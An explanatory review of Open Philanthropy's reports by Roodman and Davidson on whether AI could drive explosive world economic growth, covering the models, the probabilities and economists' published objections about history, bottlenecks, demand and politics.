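# External reviews of Open Philanthropy's reports on long-run and explosive economic growth

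## What did the two reports claim, and who reviewed them?

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of the goods and services the world produces in a year. Since 1900 it has grown by about 3% a year, doubling every 20 to 30 years. In 2020 and 2021 Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, published two reports that bear on whether growth could become roughly ten times faster this century. David Roodman, a senior adviser at Open Philanthropy, wrote the first, a statistical study of growth since 10,000 BCE. In the second, his colleague Tom Davidson examined whether advanced artificial intelligence could cause such a speed-up. Open Philanthropy asked economists and other researchers to review Davidson's report, and Davidson published links to the reviews whose writers gave permission.

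Both reports rely on the distinction between exponential and super-exponential growth. A quantity grows exponentially when its growth rate is constant. For example, an economy growing at 3% a year doubles about every 23 years. Under super-exponential growth, the rate itself keeps rising, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. Income per head in the richest countries has grown at a fairly constant 2% a year for about 150 years, but gross world product over 10,000 years looks super-exponential. Davidson estimates that its growth rate took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, then only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%.

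Another tenfold rise would bring the growth rate to 30% a year. Davidson calls anything above that "explosive growth". At 30%, the world economy would double about every 2.6 years, and a change like the electrification of Britain and the United States, which took 70 years (1880 to 1950), would take seven.

### Why a grant-maker studied growth

Open Philanthropy funded work on the risks of advanced AI and wanted to know how soon such AI might arrive. Ajeya Cotra, another researcher there, had defined "transformative AI" as AI that drives growth in gross world product to about 20–30% a year. She put the chance of it arriving at roughly 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. By her definition, transformative AI could not arrive this century if growth stayed at 3% until 2100, so strong economic grounds for expecting 3% growth would count against her forecast.

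In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Davidson (2021) gave this as the reason for his inquiry. He therefore had to show only that economics does not rule out explosive growth, not that it will happen. A reviewer could think 30% growth very unlikely and still accept much of his case.

### Roodman's curve

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, worked from a series of GWP estimates running from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The first figure is $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, which is four million people at a subsistence income of $400 each. The last is about $74 trillion, twice the level of 2000. In its simplest form, his model of that series is one equation:

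growth rate of GWP = s × Y^B

Y is gross world product (GWP). The constant s reflects how much of its output the world reinvests and how well that investment works. B measures how strongly the growth rate responds to the size of the economy. Growth is exponential if B is zero, slows as the economy gets bigger if B is negative, and speeds up if B is positive. The technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020), estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling of GWP multiplies the growth rate by about 1.46 (2 to the power 0.55).

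A positive B implies that output becomes infinite in a finite time. If one doubling takes ten years, the next takes 10 ÷ 1.46, or about 6.8 years, the one after that takes 4.7, and so on. The times shrink fast enough that the endless series of doublings takes about 32 years in total.

Roodman hoped that randomness would soften this result. His full model therefore adds random shocks, using mathematics from option pricing, so that a plague or a lucky invention can shift the later path of the economy. In some of his simulations growth takes off by 3000 BCE, and in others it still has not by 5000 CE. But when he started the simulations from the actual GWP of 2019, the chance that GWP never reached infinity was about 1 in 10^69. The median date for reaching it was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side, and growth would pass 30% a little earlier. Davidson's full report gives 2043 as the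 model's median for the first year of explosive growth, with an 80% range of 2034 to 2065.

Those ranges understate how uncertain we should be. They account for chance events in history and for error in estimating the parameters but, as Roodman notes, not for the possibility that the equation itself is wrong. He also reported that the equation fits some periods badly, including recent decades.

Roodman did not offer 2047 as a forecast. He took an infinity as a sign that a model has left the range in which it works, because a factor that could once be left out has begun to matter. He knew that in 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had fitted a similar curve to world population and announced, apparently as a joke, that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The growth rate of world population peaked in 1968 and had fallen by half by 2020. Roodman concluded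 that if the long-run pattern of economic growth continues, some finite but very large expansion is likely, with AI the most plausible cause. He also thought the world economy less stable than a century or two of steady growth makes it look, and that it could move sharply up or down. When he added exhaustible natural resources to a simulation, output rose rapidly and then collapsed.

### Davidson's argument

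A curve that fits the past is weak evidence about the future unless something explains the fit. Roodman had an explanatory mechanism in mind, and Davidson built his report on it. Economists describe production as combining inputs such as workers, machines, skills and technology. Davidson calls an input "accumulable" if higher output leads to more of it. Machines are accumulable because people invest part of what they produce in building more machines.

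Roodman gives an example in which reinvestment can increase every input. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, human capital and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation it reinvests enough to double all four. Doubling the workers, machines and skills would by itself double output, like adding a second copy of the economy. Technology has also doubled, and both copies can use all of it, since one factory's use of a design does not stop another from using it. Output therefore rises fourfold. The next generation has four times as much to reinvest, so each input triples, from two units to six, and output rises ninefold, to 36. Economists call this increasing returns, meaning that when all inputs grow by some factor, output grows by a larger one.

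Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, applies the mechanism to history in three steps.

Until the late nineteenth century, better ideas produced more food and other goods, which supported more people, who had more ideas. This is the ideas feedback loop. A small ancient population might need 3,000 years to think of enough improvements to double in size. The larger population would need less time to think of the next improvements, so growth would speed up.

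This loop ended in about 1880, when families in the leading economies began to have fewer children as they grew richer, a change known as the demographic transition. Extra output now made people richer instead of increasing the population, so labour was no longer accumulable. Machines and technology still were, but they alone did not give increasing returns. On this account, growth should have stopped accelerating soon afterwards, as it did in the richest countries.

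AI could restore the feedback loop. If AI systems could do people's work in both production and research, the world could invest its output in more of them. More ideas would lead to more output, which would allow more AI systems, which would produce more ideas. More output would then lead to more labour for the first time since the 1880s, and Davidson thinks it is natural to expect that growth would start to accelerate as it did before.

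The middle step also leads Davidson to expect stagnation if such AI does not come. Many theories yield steady exponential growth only under a knife-edge condition, where some parameter takes one exact value. In Roodman's equation, for instance, B would have to be exactly zero. Davidson prefers semi-endogenous growth models, in which ideas get harder to find, so steady income growth needs an ever-growing number of researchers. He puts about 75% probability on these models being the explanation of growth since 1900. The United Nations expects population growth to slow sharply this century. If it does, the number of researchers will grow more slowly, and so will incomes.

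His second argument for explosive growth does not depend on ancient history. It takes the models that economists built to explain twentieth-century growth and changes one assumption, so that machines can easily replace workers. Economists usually measure this ease of replacement by the elasticity of substitution. When it is below 1, whichever input is scarce limits output. Today a billion extra laptops would add to output, but the ten-billionth would add almost nothing, because nobody would be free to use it. If machines could also do the user's job, that limit would disappear. In many models, raising the elasticity between capital and labour above 1 is the crucial condition for much faster growth.

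This is a strong assumption. Davidson says AI would have to replace people in most jobs, including frontier science, starting businesses and running factories. If AI could take over only production or only research, the models give explosive growth for only some realistic parameter values. In a well-known model by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, automating a fixed set of tasks raises growth only temporarily.

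For readers who distrust all such models, Davidson adds an argument based on our ignorance of what drives growth. The growth rate has risen a great deal before, economists still dispute why, and 120 years of steady growth is too short a period to show that it cannot rise again.

### The probabilities

Davidson put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at 10% or more. He put the chance of stagnation, in which the world economy would be doubling only every 50 years or so by 2100, at 25% or more. His central estimates were about 25% for explosive growth and about 40% for stagnation, and he called both unstable. In an appendix to the full report, he gave about 30% for explosive growth and said that on another day he might have answered 15% or 60%.

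That appendix also shows how he reached his estimate. His threshold is a "virtual worker", an AI that could do anything a first-rate employee could do remotely, and he gives it about a 45% chance of existing by 2080. An AI that arrived much later might leave too little time for growth to build up before 2100. He then estimates how likely explosive growth would be once AI can replace human workers. He starts from the 80% weight he gives to theories in which ideas drive growth, raises it to 90% because several rival theories support the same conclusion, and lowers it to 80% again because no theory may hold in such an unfamiliar economy. He allows a 25% chance that an unforeseen bottleneck, a slow step that holds back everything else, would prevent explosive growth. This leaves a 60% chance of explosive growth if such AI exists (0.8 × 0.75). Multiplying that by the 45% chance of such AI gives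 27%, and a small allowance for explosive growth without it brings the total close to his rounded 30%.

Davidson researched one of the two factors in the 60% more than the other. He reached the 80% by examining growth theories one by one, but he wrote of the bottleneck figure that he had done "very little research on this question". He also thought 60% might be too low, because he would have said 75% if asked for the number directly.

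Most economists would have given a much lower estimate. In the most thorough survey of long-run forecasts that Davidson could find, every expert thought it at least 90% likely that average growth in income per head to 2100 would stay below 5% a year. The survey's organisers had shown them growth data only from 1900 onwards and had not asked about AI. Davidson therefore listed two open questions: why experts dismiss explosive growth, and what they would think of his arguments.

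### The reviewers

In June 2022, Appendix H of Davidson's report linked to eight reviews. Four of the reviewers had read the final version: the economists Ben Jones of Northwestern University, Dietrich Vollrath of the University of Houston and Paul Gaggl of the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, an economics graduate who later became known for his essays on AI. The appendix doesn't specify which version the other four read. They are Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, Jakub Growiec of the Warsaw School of Economics, and two Oxford researchers, the economist Philip Trammell and Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance. Davidson warns that he changed the report significantly after some of the reviews were written, so some criticisms may concern passages he later rewrote or dropped. By April 2024, the list on Open Philanthropy's website included a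 ninth reviewer, the AI forecaster Ege Erdil, who also reviewed the final version.

Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers of the report it was publishing, and there was no independent editor, as there would be at a journal, who could refuse to publish it. The reviews are signed and public, whereas journals usually keep referees' names and reports private. This makes them more useful to an outsider than a journal's verdict, since a reader can see what each reviewer objected to. But the list includes only people who agreed to publication, and how many declined is unknown. Charles Jones of Stanford, whose models Davidson relies on heavily, commented on the report but has no review on the list. Davidson does not state whether Open Philanthropy paid anyone.

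Davidson also cited work by several of the reviewers. He relied on a proof by Growiec about knife-edge conditions and on a survey of AI and growth that Trammell and Korinek were drafting, and he cited a study by Garfinkel whose conclusions about growth before the industrial revolution differed from his own. These reviewers were therefore well-informed critics, but they are a poor sample of what economists in general think.

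Roodman's report had no comparable review process. He published his paper as a draft, invited comments, and thanks Garfinkel, Charles Jones and three colleagues for theirs. Neither his post nor his paper links to an outside review, and Open Philanthropy seems to have published none with them. The public response was informal. A Vox newsletter praised the work, and when someone reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader replied that there was little mystery to explain. The reader argued that the economist Michael Kremer had accounted for the acceleration in 1993, and that his simple model stopped working once people no longer had more children as their incomes rose. In the reader's view, Roodman had fixed a technical problem in how economists estimate such curves but had shed no new light on whether an explosion is coming.

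## Does the history of growth make 30% a year plausible?

Growth of 30% a year is far above anything on record. China, while catching up with richer countries, never sustained more than 10%. Davidson replies that people could have used the same reasoning in 5000 BCE, when world growth had never passed 0.03%, and again in 1750, when it had never passed 0.3%. Both times, growth later rose about tenfold. The first rise took about 6,000 years and the second more than 150. A third tenfold rise by 2100 would have to be faster than either, but he points out that these intervals have been getting shorter.

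### The tenfold ratio

Ben Jones called 30% growth very unlikely, though he declined to put a number on it. He accepts that growth has sped up enormously, citing an argument by the economist Lant Pritchett. People below some minimum income starve, so average incomes in the past cannot have been lower than that minimum. Income per head in the United States is now about 100 times the minimum. At 2% a year, a hundredfold rise takes only about 230 years, so growth before about 1800 must have been much slower, and close to zero for most of history.

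Jones objects to extrapolating from the ratio of current to past growth, because the ratio depends on which past figure one picks. If growth rose from 0.3% to 3%, it rose tenfold, and another tenfold rise would take it to 30%. If it started at 0.03%, it rose a hundredfold, and the same logic would make 300% growth plausible. If it started at zero, the ratio is infinite. In each case growth rose by about three percentage points, and Jones thinks that is all history has demonstrated. Another rise of that size would take growth to about 6%.

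Part of the gap arises because Jones has income per head in mind, which hardly grew for most of history, while Davidson's figures are for GWP. GWP also grows when population does, so his ancient rates are low but not zero.

Davidson replied by imagining two economists in the year 1600, the first of whom turned out to be right. The first notes that growth has already risen from 0.03% to 0.3% and will not rule out another tenfold rise. The second answers that this ratio depends on guesses about ancient times, that growth has risen by only 0.3 percentage points, and that 3% growth would be crazy because the economy would double every 25 years.

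To keep the ratio from growing without limit, Davidson also proposed counting an ancient growth rate only if societies sustained it through several doublings of output. This rule does exclude the extreme cases. At 0.03% a year, one doubling takes about 2,300 years, but at 0.003% it takes 23,000, which is longer than the period Roodman's data cover. Even so, Davidson accepted the direction of Jones's criticism and said he was now less inclined to rely on the ratio.

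The example from 1600 is a good reason not to dismiss 30% out of hand, which is all Davidson claimed. But it is weak evidence for 30% growth, because he picked the date knowing what came next. An economist could have made the same argument in 1900, when growth was about 3%, but growth did not rise tenfold in the next 120 years.

Jones then estimated that 25 years of 30% growth would make people roughly 1,000 times richer (the actual figure is about 700). He reasoned that since Americans are now about 100 times above the starvation line, those 25 years would need ten times the progress of all human history.

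Davidson thought this overstated. Between 10,000 BCE and 1500 CE, better technology mostly went into feeding more people, so incomes barely rose while population grew by orders of magnitude. As a fairer comparison, he suggested that ten years at 30% would bring as much technological progress as the past hundred years, which is still extreme. Jones granted that he might have overstated the point and that his choice of 25 years was arbitrary. His main concern was now how long such growth would last. A century at 30% would multiply income by 250 billion, which he considered a singularity for practical purposes, but he found a limited burst of about a decade more plausible. Davidson agreed that 30% growth becomes less plausible the longer it lasts.

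Davidson and Jones disagree less than their exchange makes it sound. In the appendix on his probabilities, Davidson defines explosive growth as a period of more than ten years, starting before 2100, in which output per head grows by over 30% a year. Ten years at that rate multiplies income by about 14, so Jones's most vivid objection is to something much larger than Davidson was forecasting. Jones's other reasons for doubt, chiefly bottlenecks, do not depend on how one interprets the distant past.

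### Which trend is the default?

Dietrich Vollrath objected that the report, as he read it, takes accelerating growth as its baseline and then considers whether anything counts against it. He would put the burden of proof on anyone who expects growth to depart from the 1–4% a year it has run at since about 1850.

Vollrath's daughter tripled in weight in her first year. If she had kept tripling every year, she would have weighed about 2.7 billion pounds at 18, but she weighed a little over 100. Biologists can explain why children stop growing, and Vollrath argued that such a theory, even one that relies on delicate hormonal thresholds, predicts weight far better than extrapolating from early growth.

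Davidson answered that he had meant to present two baselines side by side, the steady growth of the past 150 years and the acceleration of the past 10,000. He thought his abstract might have given the wrong impression, so he edited it. Vollrath said the framing was not excessive, but that he had still got the sense that very fast growth was the default. He suggested opening with the modern norm of 2% and then asking whether it would last.

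The baby analogy is a good warning against extrapolating without a theory. It is a weaker guide to what the economy will do, because we know how big adults get only from seeing billions of them, and nobody has seen a fully grown economy. Vollrath did not claim otherwise. He agreed that someone in 1750 would have forecast growth of about zero and been wrong, but he thought this only stops us from ruling out explosive growth and gives no reason to expect it.

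### How well does Roodman's curve fit?

Roodman's model is the most careful version of the long-run extrapolation, but it greatly overestimates recent growth. Davidson reports that its median estimate of growth in 2020 was 7%, when the world economy had been growing at about 3.5% a year for two decades.

He did not think the conflict was very sharp. Given the earlier data, GWP in 1980 was close to the model's median. GWP in 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2019 each fell between the 20th and 30th percentiles, which is low but not shocking. Four such results in a row are harder to dismiss. If each year's random variation is independent, as the model assumes, the chance of all four falling below the 30th percentile is under 1%, though picking out a bad run after the fact makes it look more unusual than it is. Davidson notes that the run would be less surprising if the model allowed one slow period to make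 another more likely.

Davidson also compared the recent slowdown with older ones. World output grew only 1.7-fold between 200 BCE and 1000 CE, and not at all between 1200 and 1400, but acceleration resumed after each slowdown. The slowdown since 1970 has been much shorter, but output grew 5.4-fold during it, and in Roodman's equation the growth rate depends on the size of the economy. That increase in output should have multiplied the growth rate by about 2.5, but the rate did not rise. The richest countries have gone about 120 years without acceleration, while their output grew ten- to fifteenfold. When Roodman fitted his model to French income per head, every observation after 1870 fell below the model's median. Davidson thinks this points to a systematic cause, and he suggests the demographic transition.

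The poor recent fit also explains why Roodman's date for explosive growth is so early. His model treats slow growth since 1970 as bad luck that will not persist, so its projections jump back at once to the long-run curve, at about 7%. Starting from 7.1% and rising by a factor of 1.46 with each doubling of output, growth passes 30% after four doublings. They need only about 25 years, which leads to the mid-2040s. Starting from 3%, the same rule gives this:

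| Doubling | Growth rate at the start | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 23.4 |
| 2 | 4.4% | 16.2 |
| 3 | 6.4% | 11.2 |
| 4 | 9.3% | 7.8 |
| 5 | 13.6% | 5.4 |
| 6 | 19.9% | 3.8 |

Growth reaches 29% a year after six doublings, which take about 68 years. Starting from the actual growth rate therefore delays this by more than 40 years, even though growth is still assumed to accelerate.

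Davidson built a second model to make this correction. He divided history into periods in which GWP grew by a fixed factor, measured how the growth rate changed between successive periods, and projected forward from today's rate by drawing at random from those changes. The median date for explosive growth moved from 2043 to 2082, with an 80% range from 2035 to 2870. He then gave older data less weight, which moved the median to 2093 and left a 15% chance that explosive growth never happens. He considers Roodman's dates too early and his own too late, since growth might partly return to the older trend.

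The choice of weights affects the median considerably. Davidson's preferred setting gives an observation from 1820 about half the weight of one from 2000, and one from 3000 BCE about a quarter. A steeper discount, which halves the weight by 1940, delays the median by 46 years instead of ten. He calls that discount unreasonable because it lets the past 50 years dominate a forecast for the next 80. Yet according to his own theory, the mechanism that made growth accelerate stopped working in about 1880. A reader who accepts that theory has good reason to discount the older data steeply, at least until AI can do people's work. Davidson partly allows for this by saying that anyone who thinks such AI is 30 years away should push the median back by about 30 years, to around 2110.

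Roodman also fitted his model to a million years of data, and it then gave a 98% chance that civilisation eventually collapses. Davidson thinks the model should not be applied so far back, because ideas could not spread well before language and people could not accumulate much capital before they settled down. This is a fair defence, but it means that the curve holds only under certain conditions, and the dispute is about whether those conditions still hold.

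### Smooth acceleration or a single jump

The ancient figures used so far are very uncertain. When Roodman moved the data points to the tops and bottoms of their uncertainty ranges, the median date for explosive growth changed by less than five years. Davidson dropped the early data and found that the chance of explosive growth by 2100 stayed above 50% if the series began in 1300 or earlier, but not if it began in 1600.

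This stability doesn't show that the model describes the past correctly. As Davidson says, a model of this kind will eventually predict explosive growth as long as growth rises on average across the data. Growth is certainly faster today than it was in antiquity, so the model would still predict explosive growth even if the rise had come in one jump rather than along a smooth curve. Better data could therefore remove the reason for believing the forecast without changing its date much.

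Ben Garfinkel has proposed that the growth rate rose in a single slow jump between about 1500 and 1900. Davidson's own tests suggested that growth was already accelerating before the industrial revolution, but he acknowledged that Garfinkel's longer analysis, *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, reached a different conclusion. Davidson left the disagreement open, asking how long a data series must be to settle it and whether it matters if one uses population or gross world product.

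He also conceded that the data are so poor that growth might have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1600. He acknowledged that most research on very long-run growth treats the industrial revolution as a break with the past, and that growth around that time was faster than Roodman's smooth model can easily explain.

The best evidence for the smooth view comes from Michael Kremer, who in 1993 compared five regions that had been cut off from one another about 10,000 years ago: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. If more people have more ideas, the regions that started with more people should have pulled ahead. By 1500, the regions ranked in the same order by technology as by initial population. With five regions, the chance of that happening by luck is 1 in 120.

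Geography, like luck, is a rival explanation. The regions with more people were also larger and more varied, and probably had more plants and animals worth domesticating. Davidson lists looking for other explanations as a task for further research. Kremer's comparison supports the claim that population drives technology, but it covers the five regions only as they were in 1500, so it cannot show whether growth had been speeding up steadily before then.

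If Garfinkel is right, Davidson loses much of his historical evidence for a mechanism that AI could restart, but this would not show that growth has a ceiling. The economist Robin Hanson (2000) described history as a series of jumps, with farming and industry each bringing a faster steady growth rate. He tentatively predicted another jump by 2100, after which the world economy would double every two weeks or less. Davidson doubts that the timing of the next jump can be predicted from so few earlier ones, which seems right. But he adds that anyone who rules out another jump has to explain why growth jumped before and won't again. He concludes that the feedback between people and ideas probably played an important part in speeding up growth, along with structural changes around the industrial revolution that this feedback does not explain.

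### The dispute over knife-edge conditions

The steady 2% growth of the past 150 years also needs explaining. Economists could expect it to continue if they had a good theory of why growth stays constant, but Davidson argues that most of their theories depend on a knife-edge condition.

Two things change as technology improves. Researchers have already made the easy discoveries, which slows progress, and they have better tools, which speeds it up. A simple version of the standard models combines these effects in one number, φ:

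growth rate of technology = δ × R × A^(φ − 1)

R is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology and δ is a constant. If φ is exactly 1, the last term drops out, and a fixed number of researchers produces constant growth for ever. If φ is above 1, growth accelerates without limit, and if it is below 1, growth fades away. Davidson sees no reason why the two effects should cancel exactly. He compares assuming that they do to expecting an even match between a tennis player with a broken arm and one with a broken leg.

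Jakub Growiec proved in 2007 that a wide class of models needs some exact condition of this sort to yield steady growth. Davidson takes the theorem to show that such conditions are hard to avoid, but says some mechanism might enforce one of them, and Growiec agreed in private discussions. In a model by Oded Galor and David Weil, for example, faster growth leads people to have fewer children, which slows growth again, and slower growth does the reverse. Pietro Peretto (2020) proposed another mechanism, in which new firms spread research spending more thinly whenever growth would otherwise take off. Davidson admired the attempt but doubted the result, partly because in Peretto's model a ban on new firms would send output to infinity.

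In the semi-endogenous models that Davidson prefers, φ is below 1, and the growth rate of technology equals the growth rate of R, the number of researchers, divided by (1 − φ). One estimate from American data puts φ at −2.1, so the number of researchers would have to grow by 3.1% a year to keep technology growing at 1%. Davidson still calls this a knife-edge, because steady growth in technology requires steady exponential growth in population, but he considers it much less troubling than the others.

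Vollrath objected to the label. He wrote that the early models with finely tuned parameters did have the problem, but he doubted that anyone still used them as a basis for research. The semi-endogenous models link productivity growth to the number of researchers, whether or not that number grows exponentially, and they do not need an unobservable parameter to have an exact value. If population growth slows, productivity growth should slow as well.

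Davidson expects the same, so the two disagree mainly about what to infer from the model. Davidson thinks the recent pattern may be temporary because constant growth is hard to explain, and therefore takes both stagnation and explosive growth more seriously. Vollrath was unconvinced because, whatever their flaws, the theories rest on plausible mechanisms and it is very hard to make them produce explosive growth.

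Vollrath has the stronger argument in this exchange about explosive growth. An argument that growth cannot stay exactly constant for ever is little evidence about the next 80 years. If φ were 1.1 instead of 1, the number of researchers stayed fixed and technology were initially growing at 2% a year, growth would accelerate without limit, as the theory requires, but it would take about 470 years to reach 30%. Forecasts for this century already include slower population growth, so the models support Davidson's other scenario, stagnation, much more directly.

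A semi-endogenous model produces explosive growth only if the number of researchers grows far faster than the population. Vollrath thought the report's best argument was that AI could make this happen. If AI did the research, and the stock of AI grew by 20% a year while the human research workforce could grow by only 2%, productivity growth would rise about tenfold, even with ideas getting harder to find.

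## Would bottlenecks, demand or politics hold growth below 30%?

AI that did research could raise productivity quickly, but some reviewers doubted that output would rise quickly too. Jones, in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, expected whatever AI could not speed up to limit growth, and expected resistance from people who stood to lose. Vollrath thought even AI able to do every job might not make the world economy grow by 30% a year, because people might not want that many more goods and services.

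### Why fast progress can leave growth unchanged

In 2018 a farmer in Illinois set a record by harvesting 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one combine harvester. Jones uses this example to show how little such feats now matter to the economy as a whole. Farming once made up about half of GDP, but it became so productive that food got cheap and farming's share fell to a couple of per cent. Spending shifts in this way towards goods whose productivity rises slowly, a pattern economists call the Baumol effect.

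Jones's other example is computing. Under Moore's Law, the number of calculations a dollar buys has grown by more than 30% a year, yet American productivity growth has, if anything, slowed. People still pay high prices for electricity, local travel, window repairs and treatment for broken limbs. Jones thinks these bottlenecks determine how fast the economy grows, and that AI could speed up growth only by doing something no earlier technology has done.

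Davidson accepts this account of the past. He compares the economy to making a cheese sandwich. If machines make the bread and the cheese but a person still has to put them together, sandwiches can't be made faster than that person works. But he argues that full automation would leave no step that needs a person.

Jones doubted that AI would ever do every task, and he did not think full automation would be enough for explosive growth. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but putting ten times as many of them in a city would not get anyone across town sooner, and the extra traffic might slow everyone down. Faster travel needs a new kind of vehicle, which someone has to invent. Invention is also slow in places, because many theories fit any set of facts and researchers need new experiments to choose between them. If an AI system needed a bigger Large Hadron Collider to test its theories,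 everyone would have to wait for it to be built. Jones's argument about experiments does not depend on his other claim, now dated, that machine learning in 2021 was nowhere near taking over general cognitive work.

In his report, Davidson observes that the economy contains a vast number of tasks and that no essential one has yet permanently capped productivity. People have found ways to improve such tasks or do without them. This is good evidence against a permanent ceiling but much weaker evidence against a drag on growth, and Jones's case for growth far below 30% requires only a drag.

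### What would automating half of all tasks be worth?

Jones wrote that if AI took over half the tasks in the economy and became infinitely productive at them, income per head would rise by only 50%. Davidson replied that, by his calculation, output would rise fourfold.

The difference comes down to the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Suppose that all tasks count equally and that the economy starts by doing one unit of each. A standard formula for total output is:

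output = (average of x^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here x is the amount done of each task, and the elasticity equals 1/(1 − ρ). If ρ is negative, the elasticity is below 1, and a shortage of one task limits total output. When AI does an unlimited amount of half the tasks, x^ρ falls to zero for that half. The average of x^ρ then drops from 1 to 1/2, and output rises by a factor of 2^(−1/ρ).

Davidson took ρ to be −1/2, which he understood to be a standard value. This gives an elasticity of 2/3 and a fourfold rise in output. Jones wrote that he had used the usual parameter for bottlenecks but did not state it. His 50% figure implies an elasticity of about 0.37. The published exchange ends with Davidson's reply, without settling which value is right.

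Both results assume that the other half of the economy keeps the same workers. If the people whose tasks AI took over moved to the remaining tasks, and labour was the only input there, each of those tasks would get twice as much labour and output would double again. Davidson's fourfold gain would become eightfold, and Jones's 50% gain would become threefold. With full movement of workers, no elasticity could give a gain as small as 50%. Davidson notes in his report that models of this kind assume workers move smoothly and that in reality they probably would not, which would make the gain smaller.

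The table applies the same formula to other elasticities. Its last two columns show the share of tasks AI would have to take over, again with infinite productivity, to raise output about 14-fold, which is equivalent to ten years of 30% growth.

| Elasticity | Gain from half of tasks, workers stay | Gain from half of tasks, workers move | Share of tasks needed for 14-fold gain, workers stay | Share needed, workers move |
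|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 1.5 times | 3 times | 99% | 81% |
| 0.50 | 2 times | 4 times | 93% | 73% |
| 0.67 | 4 times | 8 times | 73% | 58% |
| 0.80 | 16 times | 32 times | 48% | 41% |

A fourfold gain would supply only about five years of 30% growth, and a 50% gain about a year and a half. So automating half of all tasks falls short of Davidson's threshold of ten years, even with his elasticity. But his scenario involves AI that does far more than half, and the table shows how much the result depends on the elasticity. To reach ten years if workers did not switch tasks, AI would need to take over roughly three-quarters of tasks at an elasticity of 0.67, and nearly all of them at 0.37.

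They also disagreed about timing. Davidson had suggested that expert advice, teaching and medical care are scarce enough for output to rise a great deal before the Baumol effect set in. Jones saw no reason for a delay, since prices fall as soon as quantities rise. Under the formula, the effect does begin immediately, as Jones argued, but output can still rise a great deal. With Davidson's elasticity, once AI had quadrupled the output of its half of the economy, that half's share of spending would have fallen from 50% to 33%, and total output would have risen by 78%. Even a hundredfold increase in AI's half would raise total output only 3.3-fold.

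Growth could keep accelerating if the automated share of tasks rose fast enough. Davidson gives the example of automating half of all tasks in one year, two-thirds of the remainder in the next and three-quarters of what is left in the third. Some tasks would always remain, but each would limit growth only for a while. Economists have continued to model both possibilities. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts two models in which weak links hold growth back with one that allows runaway growth despite them, if automation advances quickly enough.

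### Replacing equipment and overcoming resistance

Jones points out that doubling productivity every two and a half years would almost certainly require new equipment. The move from horses to aeroplanes required airports, supply chains and new skills, and it made stables and coach drivers redundant. The next step might be an underground railway that crosses the United States in a minute. Even if engineers could design one, somebody would still have to dig the tunnels, and the airlines' planes would become worthless.

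Davidson replied that much of the early gain would need little construction. AI systems as capable as the best human experts could offer as much legal advice, tutoring or therapy as anyone wanted, since many copies of one trained system can run at once. They could also talk a plumber or a factory worker through a job in real time, and later direct robots. This is a reasonable answer about equipment, but Jones pointed out that it doesn't address bottlenecks, because such services would make up a smaller share of GDP as they got better and cheaper.

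He also expected political resistance. Pilots, aircraft owners, doctors and lawyers would try to block whatever made them obsolete. Governments, which employ a large part of the workforce, would be unlikely to replace unionised staff quickly. Davidson had suggested that AI could do most of a doctor's work while a qualified human signed it off, but Jones thought that human would then be the bottleneck.

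Davidson agreed that politics could delay explosive growth for a long time, but not that it could prevent it permanently. He argued that if a single region let AI and robots run its economy, others would copy it or become a small part of the world economy. For example, a region that began with 1% of world output and grew at 30% a year, while everyone else grew at 3%, would need about 20 years to reach half of the total, and world growth would then be about 17%. A delay of that length would matter little if the region started in 2040, but a great deal if it started in 2080. The argument holds only if the region can buy the chips, energy and materials it needs from countries that have chosen not to follow it.

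### Would people want that much more?

Vollrath's objections would apply even if AI faced no bottlenecks in production. He pointed out that most of Davidson's models of research explain growth in productivity, whereas explosive growth is defined in terms of output. People might respond to higher productivity by working less.

He imagined a 21-year-old starting work when productivity is growing by 30% a year. If a third of that growth reached wages, her living standard would double every seven years and be four times as high by the time she was 35. She might retire then, or work 15 hours a week throughout, as John Maynard Keynes predicted people would. If people cut the labour and capital they supplied as fast as productivity rose, GWP would not grow.

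Shorter working hours could offset only a few years of explosive growth. If hours of work were the only input, cutting the working week from 40 hours to 15 would cancel about four years of 30% growth, and cancelling ten years would take a week of about three hours. Davidson added that if AI and robots did the work, people could stop working without output falling. Vollrath accepted this in principle but doubted it would happen within 50 to 100 years. Later in the exchange, he agreed that output would probably come to depend on technology and machines alone. But he thought people might then choose to own fewer machines, and asked how many robot servants one family could use.

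Vollrath's other objection is that spending shifts towards products whose productivity grows slowly. If productivity grows by 50% a year in one product and 10% in another, and people want some of both, the first gets cheaper, spending moves to the second, and average growth falls towards 10%. Manufacturers have become very good at making refrigerators, for example, but nobody owns a dozen, and people spend the savings on holidays, surgery or classes. Vollrath saw two ways AI might prevent this slowdown. It might raise productivity quickly in every product, or it might keep inventing new kinds of product. He doubted the first, because he did not want dinner at a restaurant with his wife to be faster or more efficient.

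Open Philanthropy asked reviewers how likely explosive growth would be if AI could replace humans in all tasks. Vollrath put the chance of explosive growth at about 20% for productivity and about 0% for GWP, citing the economist Alex Tabarrok's line: "The growth rate in heaven is zero".

### Catch-up, Jeff Bezos and robots

Davidson first replied to Vollrath that most people are far from having enough. Average world income was about a sixth of the American average, so output could rise sixfold just by bringing everyone up to the American level. Vollrath called this a good counter-argument. He allowed that the limits he had in mind might be a century away, since billions of people still lack basic durable goods, though growth of 30% a year would bring those limits much closer. Output growing at that rate rises sixfold in about seven years.

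Davidson put a bolder version to Jones, who was harder to persuade. In it, everyone comes to consume as much as people who spend $1 million a year do now. From an average of $10,000, that is a hundredfold rise, which would take 18 years at 30% growth. Jones replied that this was a different subject from the growth of the richest economies. Most countries do not use the technology that already exists, and economists usually blame weak property rights, corruption, unstable government or war. He had seen no argument that AI would fix any of these, but granted that faster growth would be more achievable if it somehow did.

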